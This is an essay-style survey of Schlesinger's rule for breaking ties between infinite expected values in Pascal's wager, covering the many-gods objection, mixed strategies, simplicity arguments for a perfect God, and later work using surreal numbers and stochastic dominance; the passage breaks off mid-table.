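# Schlesinger's tie-breaking principle and the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

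## The tie between rival gods, and Schlesinger's rule for breaking it (to 1994)

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for trying to, based on what a person stands to gain from belief rather than on evidence that God exists. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left it among the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He reasoned that an infinite reward, even an uncertain one, is worth any finite stake. Critics have long replied with what philosophers call the many-gods objection, that other gods might also offer an infinite reward, so the same reasoning would support each of them equally well. In 1994 the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing the bet most likely to pay off when several have infinite expected value.

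### The wager as a table

Pascal wrote the passage on two sheets of paper, filled on both sides with corrections and afterthoughts, so every orderly version of the argument is a reconstruction. The usual reconstruction, which Alan Hájek sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, uses expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a game costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. A player is equally likely to end up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected utility of playing is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½. Staying out is worth 0, so it makes sense to play.

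Pascal's wager involves two possible acts and two possible states of the world. Wagering for God means adopting the belief and way of life that God rewards.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The three f's stand for any finite values, such as the pleasures a believer gives up for nothing or the comforts of an undisturbed atheist. The rest of the argument follows from two rules of arithmetic. Adding a finite number to infinity leaves infinity, and so does multiplying infinity by any positive number, however small. The addition rule has good support in Pascal's own words. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, cites the remark that unity "joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and takes Pascal to have thought of salvation as the best thing possible for a person.

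Now let p be a person's credence that God exists, meaning the probability that he or she gives to the claim. Then:

E(wager for God) = ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

E(wager against God) = f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite.

Any credence p above zero therefore gives the same infinite expected value, whether it is one half or one in a billion. An atheist who is certain that God does not exist has no reason to bet, because his credence is exactly zero and infinity times zero is conventionally zero.

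Pascal may not have meant to claim this much. At one point he treats the odds as even, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss", and most readers have been glad that the argument doesn't need it. Golding (1996), reviewing the collection *Gambling on God*, thought these readers were misreading Pascal. In Golding's view, Pascal brought in the infinite prize to answer someone who accepts even odds but fears staking too much, not someone who finds God improbable. Golding may well be right about what Pascal intended, but philosophers attack and defend the version in which any positive credence is enough, and the problem of rival gods starts with that version.

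### Rival gods

Denis Diderot saw the problem in the eighteenth century, remarking that an imam "could reason just as well this way". The wager's table has one column for Pascal's God existing and one for his not existing, but the second column includes the possibility that another god exists instead.

Later writers added more rival gods. In 1966 James Cargile described a way to generate infinitely many by imagining, for each real number x, a god who likes contemplating x more than any other activity. In 1982 J. L. Mackie drew on actual religions, pointing out that the one church offering salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin.

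Not every god on such a list threatens Pascal's wager. As Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, a rival must offer an infinite reward, or betting on a god who does will have a higher expected value. He suspects that Kali and Odin offer no such reward. The routes to salvation must also exclude one another. If every god on the list saves anyone who holds certain shared beliefs, a person who holds them can be wrong about God's favourite number and still be saved.

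Another problem is that a person cannot give a positive credence to every one of Cargile's gods, since there is one for each real number. The gods exclude one another, so their credences cannot add up to more than 1, and only a countable number of them can be above zero. Nearly all of the gods must therefore get a credence of zero, or one smaller than any ordinary positive number, and the arithmetic above then gives them no infinite expectation. Jeff Jordan, who edited *Gambling on God*, similarly argued that the mere possibility of a god does not oblige anyone to give it a positive probability. But two serious rivals are enough for the many-gods objection, so it does not depend on Cargile's gods.

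Some defenders have tried to exclude rival gods by arguing that Catholicism and unbelief were the only candidates for Pascal's audience, Parisians of the 1660s. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, considers this bad history. The French had known of Islam since the Crusades and of Greek and Roman paganism since the Renaissance, and had fought several wars over Protestantism. Jordan's more modest defence, which he called ecumenical, was that the wager may not pick out a god but at least shows that one should be a theist of some kind. That fails if there is any chance of infinite reward outside theism. Michael Martin imagined a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't, and an atheistic Buddhist may hold that thoughts of God keep a person from nirvana.

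A small example shows how the objection affects the expected values. Suppose someone gives credence 0.1 to god A, 0.01 to god B, 0.001 to god C and the remaining 0.889 to there being no god. At most one of the three gods exists, and each gives an infinite reward to his own followers and nothing special to anyone else. For comparison, the middle column below shows the expected value of the reward if it were worth a million units instead of infinitely many, ignoring the ordinary burdens and benefits of worship.

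| Wager for | Credence | Prize worth 1,000,000 | Infinite prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| God A | 0.1 | 100,000 | ∞ |
| God B | 0.01 | 10,000 | ∞ |
| God C | 0.001 | 1,000 | ∞ |

With a finite prize, god A is ten times as good a bet as B and a hundred times as good as C. With an infinite prize, all three bets have the same expected value. For C it is ∞ × 0.001 plus a finite amount, which is infinite, and for A it is no greater. The infinite prize let Pascal ignore how small p was, but it also means that expected value gives no reason to prefer the likelier god.

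The example is a mild case, because its gods only withhold their reward from outsiders. In Saka's version of Diderot's imam, Yahweh and Allah each send the other's worshippers to infinite punishment. A worshipper of either then faces some chance of +∞ and some chance of −∞, and because the sum ∞ − ∞ is undefined, there is no tie to break.

### The same tie with one god

It turns out that rival gods aren't needed to produce the tie. Antony Duff showed this in a short article of 1986, and Hájek later developed the point at length. Take Pascal's original table, with its one God, and add an act that Pascal didn't consider: toss a fair coin, wager for God if it lands heads, and wager against if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy, because a chance device picks the act. Its expected utility is

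½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞,

exactly that of wagering for God outright. The coin is only one device among many. Someone could wager for God only if a die lands six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, and the expectation would still be infinite.

Duff's own point applied to any action, not just tossing a coin, because whatever a person does, there is some small chance of ending up a believer anyway. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek gives the case of someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger. As long as there is a positive chance that this person will one day wager for God, going for the hamburger has infinite expected utility too. So does a determined effort to avoid belief, since the effort might fail. Saka applies the argument to brushing one's teeth. There is some chance of heaven with or without brushing, so both options have infinite expected utility,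 and the benefit to the gums makes no difference.

This objection is more fundamental than the complaint about rival gods. Diderot, Cargile and Mackie objected that Pascal's table has too few columns. Duff and Hájek can accept the columns, the infinite reward, the positive credence and the principle that one should maximise expected utility, and still deny that the conclusion follows, because every other option also has the highest expected utility available. Hacking and Mackie had both conceded that the argument was at least valid, though neither supported the wager.

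In 2011 Bradley Monton replied without disputing the arithmetic. He argued that if the coin lands tails, the person is back in the original position and has the same reason to toss again. If the person keeps tossing, the coin will eventually land heads with probability 1. The next year Robertson found a sequence for which this fails. The person rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, wagering for God only if some die lands 1. The chance of never wagering is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that with uncountably many opportunities to roll, the probability of wagering for God returns to 1, though they granted that nobody could physically carry this out. Even if Monton is right, his reply helps only against mixed strategies, since a person who keeps tossing a coin between god A and god B will settle on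 whichever comes up first.

### Schlesinger's rule

George Schlesinger (1925–2013), a Budapest-born philosopher and ordained rabbi, taught at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill from 1967 to 1999. He wrote on time, probability and the philosophy of religion. He defended the wager with William Lycan in 1989 and then alone in "A Central Theistic Argument", his chapter in *Gambling on God* (1994).

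The chapter discusses the many-gods objection, Duff's argument, and the older complaint that a bet for personal gain is no basis for piety. Schlesinger replied to that complaint that a desire for salvation, if it is greed at all, is a noble greed. His principle for breaking ties, on page 90, is that where the expectations are infinite, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its ...". On page 97 he restated this as advice to try to raise the probability of winning the prize.

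The wagers on the three gods all have infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't separate them. Under Schlesinger's rule, one compares the chances of getting the reward instead. The chance is 0.1 with God A, 0.01 with B and 0.001 with C, so by this rule one should wager for A.

The same reasoning applies to the coin toss. Suppose A is the only god under consideration, still with a credence of 0.1. Wagering for A outright gives a 0.1 chance of salvation. Tossing a coin to decide gives 0.05, and wagering only if a die lands six gives about 0.017. Someone who goes for a hamburger instead, with one chance in a thousand of later converting, has a chance of 0.0001. Wagering outright always gives the best chance of salvation, because any chance device that might choose against the wager lowers that chance.

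Schlesinger's two wordings agree in these cases, but they can give different answers in others. Suppose god A is a strict predestinarian who saves only one in a thousand of his followers, while B and C save all of theirs. Taken literally, the page-90 wording still favours A, because A is the god most likely to exist. Yet the chance of being saved by following A is now 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, which is lower than the chance with C and far lower than the chance with B. A person who wants to win the prize should therefore follow B. The page-97 wording is the better statement of the rule because it implies this choice.

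It also shows how much a believer must assume. Golding asked what entitles Schlesinger to suppose that belief in the most probable god is necessary for infinite bliss, or even likely to improve one's chances of it. The rule itself doesn't justify that assumption. Applying it requires the probability of salvation given each act, which depends only partly on one's credence that a given god exists.

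The god who most worried Golding was an all-accepting one who grants bliss to everybody, atheists included. If we add such a god to the original three with a credence of 0.2, followers of A have a 0.3 chance of salvation, followers of B 0.21, followers of C 0.201 and atheists 0.2. Every option now has infinite expected utility, so atheism joins the tie. But the order doesn't change, because the all-accepting god adds the same amount to every row. The page-97 wording of Schlesinger's principle can therefore accommodate him, even if he is fairly probable. He is a problem for the page-90 wording, since he is now the most probable of the four gods and a bet on him requires nothing.

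It is less clear how the rule fits with ordinary decision theory. Saka describes a two-stage procedure in which the prospect of an infinite reward first settles that one should choose religion over irreligion, and evidence then settles which religion. That works well enough if only believers have a chance at the infinite reward. But given Duff's point, the hamburger eater has an infinite expectation too, so the first stage eliminates nobody. Probability then has to settle both whether to be religious and which religion to choose. Golding suggested that if expected utility doesn't distinguish a large chance of infinite bliss from a tiny one, perhaps nobody should trust it to compare infinite rewards with finite ones either.

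Schlesinger had another answer to Duff, which is hard to reconcile with his rule. He suggested that the afterlife may have good qualities besides its infinite bliss, and that these may await only those who sought belief, not those who stumbled into it. Golding's objection seems decisive. If finite goods in heaven count, so do the finite sacrifices of a religious life on earth, and the worry about wagering too much returns. Pascal had introduced the infinite reward precisely to remove that worry. Golding avoids this problem with his own principle, published in the same year as Schlesinger's, that when an infinite value is at stake, one should ignore all finite values and take the option with the best chance of attaining the infinite one.

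Pascal states neither principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek calls Schlesinger's "a friendly addition" and holds that Pascal's argument is apparently invalid without something like it. Roy Sorensen, in another chapter of *Gambling on God*, objected that Schlesinger's principle is ad hoc. Whether it has a deeper justification is a question for infinite decision theory.

The addition also makes the wager depend on the relative probabilities of the gods. Pascal could say that "reason can decide nothing here" because his argument required only that God's existence have some positive probability. Schlesinger can't say this, because if reason could decide nothing, A, B and C would have equal credences, or none, and a rule that ranks them by probability could not choose between them. The rule is also neutral between religions. If A and C had each other's credences, it would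 favour C just as firmly.

Schlesinger's reply to the many-gods objection therefore needs both his rule and a claim about which god is the most probable. He argued that an absolutely perfect God is the most probable because it is the simplest of the theistic hypotheses. A reader could accept the rule but rank the gods differently, or could agree that a perfect God is the most probable but see no reason why probability should decide between infinite expectations.

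## The claim that a perfect God is the most probable, and its critics (1989 to 2018)

Schlesinger and William Lycan argued that a perfect God is the most probable in "You Bet Your Life" (1989), which Schlesinger's 1994 chapter largely restates. They used evidence to narrow the candidates to the gods of actual religions, and then simplicity to choose among those.

Under Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule, even very weak evidence can favour one god over another. A great many people have testified to the god of Abraham, whereas nobody has reported a visit from one of Cargile's number-loving gods. Graham Oppy, in *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, writes that atheists and agnostics typically see no more reason, or hardly any more, to believe in the Christian God than in countless others. Even slightly more reason is enough under the rule, so a doubter who wants to treat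 the invented gods as equally probable has to say that centuries of testimony are no evidence at all.

Several gods remain after this step, because several religions have testimony behind them. Lycan and Schlesinger compared the choice between them with a familiar problem in science. According to Galileo's law, a ball dropped from rest falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8. It has therefore fallen 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. Someone could propose a gerrymandered rival instead, such as

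s = ½gt² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3).

The extra term is zero at one, two and three seconds, so the rival fits all three measurements perfectly. At four seconds, Galileo's law gives 78.4 metres and the rival gives 84.4. Before making the fourth measurement, physicists would bet on Galileo's law because it is simpler. Lycan and Schlesinger thought that a person choosing between gods should also bet on the simpler hypothesis.

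Schlesinger (1984), in *The Availability of Evidence in Support of Religious Belief*, had already explained why he thought a perfect God was the simplest hypothesis. He held that a hypothesis is simpler the shorter its complete statement, and "absolutely perfect" is a complete description in two words. He credited the idea to the medieval theologian Anselm. A perfect being has exactly those properties that make a being more excellent, so he must be omnipotent, omniscient and just. A god who is perfect except that he is not quite just takes longer to describe, because one must add how he is unjust, and how far.

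Schlesinger acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as excellent. Some might admire a being who never stops learning more than one who already knows everything. He replied that there could still be a fact about which is better, even if nobody has worked it out. That may defend the claim that "absolutely perfect" is a complete description of God, one that determines even whom he saves. But it makes the description less useful to someone placing a bet, who may not be able to work out from it whom God saves.

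### Whether the simplest god is the likeliest

The tie-breaking rule ranks gods by probability, so simplicity matters only if simpler hypotheses are more probable. In 1984 Schlesinger granted that philosophers disagree about this. Some think the simplest of several equally supported hypotheses is the most likely to be true, while others think scientists prefer it for some other reason, such as convenience. If convenience is the only reason, being easy to describe doesn't make a perfect God more probable.

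The comparison with physics also seems weaker than it first appears. Anyone who doubts Galileo's law can test it by dropping a ball for four seconds, and simple laws have passed a great many tests of that kind, while simple gods have no such record. However, Schlesinger doesn't have to show that a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than atheism. Atheism may well be the simplest hypothesis of all, but he only needs to rank bets that promise an infinite reward, and atheism promises none.

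A harder case is an absolutely evil god. Two words are enough to describe him too, and one can work out his other properties by asking what would make him more evil. If brevity and completeness make a hypothesis probable, he should be about as probable as the perfect God.

Schlesinger had another principle that would exclude him. He proposed in 1984 that a person's inclination to worship a god should depend on how worthy of worship the god is, as well as on how likely he is to exist:

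justified inclination to worship D = probability that D exists × worshippability of D.

Schlesinger's principle is that when two gods are equally probable, one should prefer the more worshippable, and no being is more worshippable than a perfect one. He modelled this on ordinary betting, where a gambler multiplies the prize by the chance of winning it. The principle gives a reason to prefer the perfect God to the evil one, but it doesn't make the perfect God more likely to exist, so it can't be used with the 1994 rule, which breaks ties by probability alone.

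"Absolutely perfect" may also have more than one meaning. Oppy, in *Perfection, Near-Perfection, Maximality, and Anselmian Theism*, distinguishes two readings of Anselm's phrase about a being than which none greater can be conceived. It may mean a being of ideal excellence, or one with the greatest possible excellence. If complete justice and complete mercy conflict, an ideally excellent being could not exist, because he would need both. The most excellent possible being would strike the best balance between them, but a bettor could not work out what that balance was from the words "absolutely perfect" alone.

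Schlesinger also appealed to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation, and to testimony and sublimity. Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that these considerations beg the question. Someone who accepts a version of the principle strong enough to support a particular kind of theism is probably a theist already and doesn't need the wager, while someone who rejects it has no reason to think theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism, or a personal god more probable than the remote creator of the deists. Saka thinks the appeals to testimony, simplicity and sublimity face similar challenges, which Robert Amico also pressed in 1994. The objection seems too hasty for testimony, since an agnostic can treat a report as slight evidence without already believing it. It is more convincing for sublimity, because an agnostic has no obvious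 reason to expect the grander of two gods to be the real one.

### From a perfect being to a religion

A reader who accepts that a perfect being is the most probable god still has to decide how to act on that, which in practice usually means joining a religion. In *Betting on God*, Bradley Armour-Garb (1999) argued that Lycan and Schlesinger can't solve the many-gods problem by borrowing the methods of empirical science. One reason to agree with him is that Lycan and Schlesinger judged a hypothesis by how simply it describes a god, whereas a religion's members worship a particular god. Fitting the description "absolutely perfect" is neither necessary nor sufficient for being that god.

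A god doesn't have to be perfect to be the one a religion worships. If the god who spoke to Moses existed but fell slightly short of omnipotence, Jews would be mistaken about how powerful he is, but he would still be the god they worship. Perfection isn't sufficient either, because a perfect being might exist who has never spoken to anybody, and no religion would be about him. The simplicity of describing a god as perfect may therefore make it more likely that some perfect being exists, without making it more likely that Judaism or any other religion is true.

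A defender could reply that perfection is part of what believers mean by "God", so a being who fell short of it would not be the God of Judaism or Christianity. That deals with the god of Moses, but it doesn't connect the silent perfect being to any religion. The defender also needs the premise that if a perfect being exists, he is the one whom this particular religion worships. Jews, Christians and Muslims all call their god perfect, so the simplicity of the word can't support that premise for one religion over the others. The support would have to come from history or revelation, and the defender would then be relying on historical evidence where Lycan and Schlesinger relied on simplicity.

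Armour-Garb thought the many-gods objection could be answered in another way. Saka lists him among those who hold that the wager at least supports belief in some supreme being, the ecumenical position that Jordan also defended.

### The defences from tradition and from Pascal's audience

Jordan excludes invented gods by appealing to tradition, whereas Lycan and Schlesinger appealed to simplicity. He points out that people sensibly ignore some possibilities. A tossed coin could land on its edge, but anyone betting on it treats heads and tails as the only outcomes. Jordan thinks we may likewise ignore gods without "the backing of a living tradition". Generations of intelligent people have examined the traditional gods, but nobody has done that for a god that a philosopher recently invented.

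In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2012), Lawrence Pasternack doubts that this examination was worth much. He distinguishes intellectual peers, who reason equally well, from epistemic peers, who also share a body of knowledge. Thomas Aquinas may have been as clever as Isaac Newton, but he argued for God as the first mover without knowing the principle of inertia, by which a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. Tradition also held for centuries that demons spread disease. Pasternack adds that an appeal to religious tradition will hardly impress the unbelievers the wager is meant to persuade.

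He is right that tradition can't make its rivals negligible, but Jordan may not need it to. If vetting by past generations is even slight evidence, the tie-breaking rule will favor a traditional god over an invented one that is otherwise equally credible. The greater difficulty is that tradition supports too many gods. As Rebus Community's *Non-Standard Arguments for God's Existence* points out, one might dismiss a perverse invented deity and still have to choose among Vishnu, Yahweh and Allah.

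Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, raised epistemological and anthropological objections to Jordan's restriction, and argued that Schlesinger's appeal to the simplest hypothesis fails for similar reasons. In his encyclopedia article, Saka complains that Jordan limits the wager to "genuine options" but never defines them. If an option is genuine only when it doesn't seem bizarre to someone, the test is hard to distinguish from prejudice.

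James Franklin and Nicholas Rescher avoided the problem by limiting the wager to Pascal's own audience. Saka doubts the history behind this, but even if the history is right, the wager would be good advice only for certain Parisians of Pascal's time. A reader today who takes both Christianity and Islam seriously would still need some way to choose between them.

### Whom a perfect God would reward

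The wager depends on knowing what a person must do to be saved, and religious thinkers disagree about this. Pasternack notes that universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, had supporters among early Christian theologians, including Origen and Gregory of Nyssa, and later among Quakers and Unitarians. Other writers have imagined a god who prefers doubters. A speaker in David Hume's *Dialogues* suggests that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only the philosophical sceptics, and Leslie Stephen used the idea against Pascal in 1898.

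Suppose someone is persuaded by the simplicity argument and gives a perfect God a credence of 0.05 and every other god zero. He isn't sure whom a perfect God would reward, so he divides the 0.05 as follows.

| A perfect God who rewards | Credence | Believer's chance of the prize | Honest doubter's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| only believers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| everyone | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
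| only honest doubters | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.05** | **0.04** | **0.04** |

Belief and doubt both have infinite expected utility, and both give a 0.04 chance of the prize, so Schlesinger's rule doesn't favor either. A better argument for a perfect God wouldn't break the tie. If the person's credence rose tenfold, to 0.5, and he divided it in the same proportions, each chance would rise to 0.4. The god who rewards everyone makes no difference to the choice, which is why Pasternack calls a bet on him wasted. The choice depends on whether a perfect God is more likely to reward only believers or only doubters, and calling him the simplest god doesn't show which is more likely.

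In his chapter, Schlesinger offers believers one argument, that if God exists, no reasoning that leads people to believe in him can be bad. Saka replies that this depends on what God cares about, since God might give people credit for true beliefs only when they hold them on good evidence.

Schlesinger himself had complicated this further in his 1984 paper. He argued that a perfectly just God would not let anyone lose salvation through an honest mistake, and so would make his existence plain to every well-disposed person. An agnostic who finds the evidence inadequate must therefore conclude either that this God does not exist or that his own doubt is less honest than he supposed. By this reasoning, an agnostic who is certain that his doubt is honest should give no credence to a perfect God who rewards only believers. If he removes that God's row and changes nothing else, his chance of salvation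 is 0.03 if he believes and 0.04 if he doubts.

But he may not be entitled to leave the other rows alone. A God who rewards only doubters turns away sincere believers, which looks equally unjust. Craig Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, argues that a morally perfect god would not exclude anyone from salvation for an innocent belief. He considers Philip Quinn's reply that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so nobody can complain of not getting it. Duncan compares this with a teacher who gives sweets to everyone in the class except one child with red hair. The teacher has treated that child badly, even though none of the children had earned a sweet.

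Duncan leaves open the possibility of gods who save only one group, because his moral argument might be mistaken. He puts their probability at a small fraction of 1% at most, and then asks which of them is more probable. Scripture gives some support to a god who favours Christians and none to a god who favours sceptics. But the wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. If a god has left people in that position, Duncan finds it less appalling for him to reward those who respect the lack of evidence than those who believe in spite of it. He thinks that nobody can weigh these considerations precisely enough to say which god is more likely. Schlesinger's rule can't be applied without such a ranking.

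Part of this argument is weak, because two tiny probabilities can still be easy to rank, as one in a million and one in a billion are. If scripture made the Christian god even twice as likely as his sceptical rival, the rule would favour Christianity, however small both probabilities were. Duncan's stronger point is that the evidence of scripture and the morality of a god's policy are hard to weigh against each other. He also notes that theologians who thought God would condemn unbelievers usually thought he had given them ample evidence, as Schlesinger's theologian did in 1984. The wager retains the condemnation without assuming that evidence, which makes the condemnation look unjust.

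Pasternack offers a way to exclude some of the gods who prefer doubters. A person can't sensibly wager on a god who forbids wagering, since the wager itself would break the god's rule. But the doubter in the table doubts because the evidence seems inadequate to him, not because he has chosen such a god. Duncan points out that he doesn't even have to believe in one. The chance that a god would reward him for doubting still counts in his favour.

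Duncan thinks imperfect gods don't help to break the tie, although an unfair policy is no evidence against a god who is not supposed to be fair. A morally flawed god who favours Christians is not the God whom Christian scripture describes, so scripture is no evidence for him, and there is no reason to think him more likely than a flawed god who favours sceptics.

### What reason would have to decide

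Comparing the probabilities of different gods is hard to reconcile with Pascal's remark that reason can decide nothing here. He made the remark in an early version of the argument, before he introduced the infinite reward, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several interpretations of it. Edward McClennen reads this early version as one in which the bettor does not assign a probability to God's existence.

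Others take Pascal to mean that the chances are even. Thomas Morris imagines someone who finds the evidence on both sides equally balanced. This works for a choice between God and no God, but not for several gods at once. Three gods that exclude one another can't each have a probability of one half, because the total would be one and a half. Schlesinger's rule requires one god to be more probable than the others, and neither reading provides that.

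The rule fits best with a weaker reading, on which we can't establish by reason whether God exists but can still judge some gods more credible than others. This reading is coherent, since a person may have no idea whether there is life on a distant planet and still think bacteria more likely there than elephants. It is also compatible with Pascal's later argument.

But to use Schlesinger's principle, the bettor must settle a lot by reason. In the table, the bettor must judge whether a perfect God is more likely to save only believers or only doubters. With more gods, some of whom save the followers of two or three religions, even a complete ranking of the gods by probability would not be enough. Suppose one way of life would satisfy only the most probable god, while another would satisfy the second and third. To choose between them, the bettor has to know whether the second and third together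 are more probable than the first, which requires at least a rough probability for each god.

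## The rule tested by infinite decision theory (1994 to the present)

In simple cases, Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule agrees with common sense. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, compare two heavens that are equally pleasant and both endless. A bet on the first gives a 0.000001 chance of getting in, and a bet on the second gives a 0.999999 chance. Anyone who doesn't get in ceases to exist. It seems obvious that one should bet on the second heaven, as the rule recommends, even though both bets have infinite expected utility. Duff had accepted the stranger conclusion that, on Pascal's premises, nobody has any reason to try to become more likely to believe in God.

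Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist who distrusted infinite utilities, had considered a similar pair of acts in 1983, one with a 0.99 chance of heaven and the other with a 0.01 chance. Hájek quotes Jeffrey's view that the agent "would and should strongly prefer" the first.

An intuition about two heavens doesn't justify a general rule, though. Sorensen had called Schlesinger's principle ad hoc, and Bartha (2007) explains in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* that answering him requires deriving the principle from a systematic account of rational preference. Saka similarly complained that nobody had justified choosing in two stages, first by expected utility and then by probability.

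Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight, but he considers Pascal's own argument invalid without it. Schlesinger can concede that and still have a good argument of his own, provided the rule has some justification.

### The rule as a principle of ordinary betting

Decision theorists defend expected utility by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if maximising it. One of these, the better-chances condition, is that if two gambles have the same two prizes, one should prefer the gamble with the greater chance of the better prize. Bartha points out that Schlesinger's rule extends this condition to infinite prizes.

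He also proves that the condition follows from simpler ones, and the proof works however good the prizes are. Suppose one bet gives a 0.1 chance of heaven and another gives a 0.05 chance, and losing either bet leads to the same ordinary life.

1. A 0.05 chance of heaven amounts to a 0.1 chance of winning a coin toss for heaven.
2. A coin toss for heaven is worse than heaven itself, because it replaces heaven with ordinary life half the time.
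3. A 0.1 chance of heaven is therefore better than a 0.1 chance of the coin toss, because improving one prize in a gamble improves the gamble.

Someone who agrees with Duff that the two bets are equally good has to deny that improving a prize always improves a gamble. That denial follows from the arithmetic of ∞, since half of ∞ is still ∞. But the principle denied is one of the conditions from which decision theorists derive the instruction to maximise expected utility. McClennen had made this point against Pascal, and it also counts against Duff. If infinite utilities violate the conditions that support expected utility, the tie between infinite expectations gives no special reason to consider the bets equally good. Schlesinger's rule then looks more like a part of the theory that still holds when the prizes become infinite than a repair to a sound theory.

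Bartha has to give up continuity but keeps the other conditions. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Pascal's bettor violates this condition because he prefers any chance of heaven, however small, to a pleasant afternoon, so no gamble on heaven is exactly as good as the afternoon.

### Replacing the infinity sign

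Hájek showed how to avoid the tie by measuring salvation with a different kind of infinite number. The mathematician John Conway had constructed the surreal numbers, a system that contains all the ordinary numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Its first infinite number is ω, which is greater than every whole number. Unlike ∞, ω follows the ordinary rules of algebra, so ω/2 is less than ω, and ω + 1 is greater.

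If salvation is worth ω and a person's credence in God is p, then

E(wager outright) = pω + a finite amount

E(toss a coin to decide) = ½pω + a finite amount.

For the three gods with credences of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the wagers are worth about 0.1ω, 0.01ω and 0.001ω. Each wager exceeds the next by an infinite margin, whatever the finite amounts are, so expected utility ranks them in the order Schlesinger wanted without a separate tie-breaking principle.

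Surreal numbers also settle some choices that Schlesinger's rule leaves tied. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, describe three bets on a fair coin, each with an infinite prize for heads. On tails, the first pays nothing, the second pays 10,000 and the third costs 10,000. Each bet has the same one-half chance of the prize, so the rule can't rank them. In surreal numbers they are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000. Similarly, in Saka's example of brushing one's teeth, the benefit to the gums can now count, as long as brushing doesn't alter the chance of heaven.

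Chen and Rubio prove that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, adapted from the standard ones, can be represented as maximising surreal expected utility. Sorensen and McClennen had asked for this kind of foundation. Chen and Rubio then apply the theory to rival gods and conclude that the right wager depends on a person's credences. The wager is therefore coherent, but it can't show that people should be religious regardless of how confident they are in theism and its alternatives.

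Surreal numbers also allow a new way to decline the wager. A credence can be infinitely small, such as 1/ω, and a 1/ω chance of a prize worth ω has an expected value of just 1. Oppy had suggested that some people's credence in God might be infinitesimal, and Hájek notes that someone considering infinitely many equally credible gods might well give each an infinitesimal credence. A positive credence would then not be enough to make the wager worth taking.

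Hájek thinks these repairs have a more serious problem. Pascal took salvation to be the best thing possible, but if it is worth ω, something could be better. ω + 1 is better than ω, 2ω is twice as good, and ω² is better than ω by the same factor as ω is better than 1. It is hard to see how any number could meet all of Pascal's requirements. If a second salvation would add nothing to the first, then S + S = S, and halving both sides gives S = ½S, which brings back the tie with the coin toss.

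Jackson and Rogers reply that this is a problem for Pascal's theology, not for a revised wager. That seems fair as a defence of wagering in general, but it works less well for Schlesinger, who appealed to the principle of sufficient reason in arguing for a perfect God. Hájek asks why God would make salvation worth ω when he could have made it worth ω + 1, and a perfect God would presumably need a reason for that choice.

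Bartha tries to avoid the problem by measuring only how good one outcome is relative to another, compared with a worse base outcome, so salvation never needs a value of its own. Salvation is infinitely better than a pleasant life if a person would give up the pleasant life for any chance of salvation, however small, and otherwise get the base outcome. Measured relative to salvation, salvation itself scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0. A wager's expected score is then the probability of salvation, so maximising it means following Schlesinger's rule. Bartha calls Schlesinger's response "essentially correct".

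There is no number here to which one could add 1, and salvation can be the best outcome there is. But the scores come from preferences the bettor already has. In a note, Bartha grants that Pascal's argument has no force for someone who wouldn't trade every earthly good for a small chance of salvation. His theory shows that a person with Pascal's preferences can follow the rule consistently, but it gives nobody else a reason to acquire those preferences.

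### When the better chance costs more

Stochastic dominance requires weaker assumptions. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. The test needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't matter what infinity times one half is. Tarsney (2019) applies the test to several versions of Pascal's wager in *Exceeding Expectations*. If one option has a 0.1 chance of an infinite prize and another has a 0.01 chance, and both have a value of 10 otherwise, the first dominates the second.

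Dominance can even decide some cases where the expected values are undefined. Tarsney considers these two options:

| | Infinite loss | 9 units | Infinite gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Second option | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Each option's expectation includes ∞ − ∞, so expected utility cannot rank them. But the second option has a 0.99 chance of at least 9 units, compared with 0.91 for the first, and a higher chance of the infinite gain. The second therefore dominates the first, and Schlesinger's rule also favours it.

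The two principles lead to different choices when a better chance of heaven means a worse earthly life. Suppose one religion gives a 0.10 chance of heaven and otherwise a life worth 5, while a less demanding one gives a 0.05 chance of heaven and otherwise a life worth 10.

| | Chance of at least 5 | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of heaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding religion | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
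| Easier religion | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

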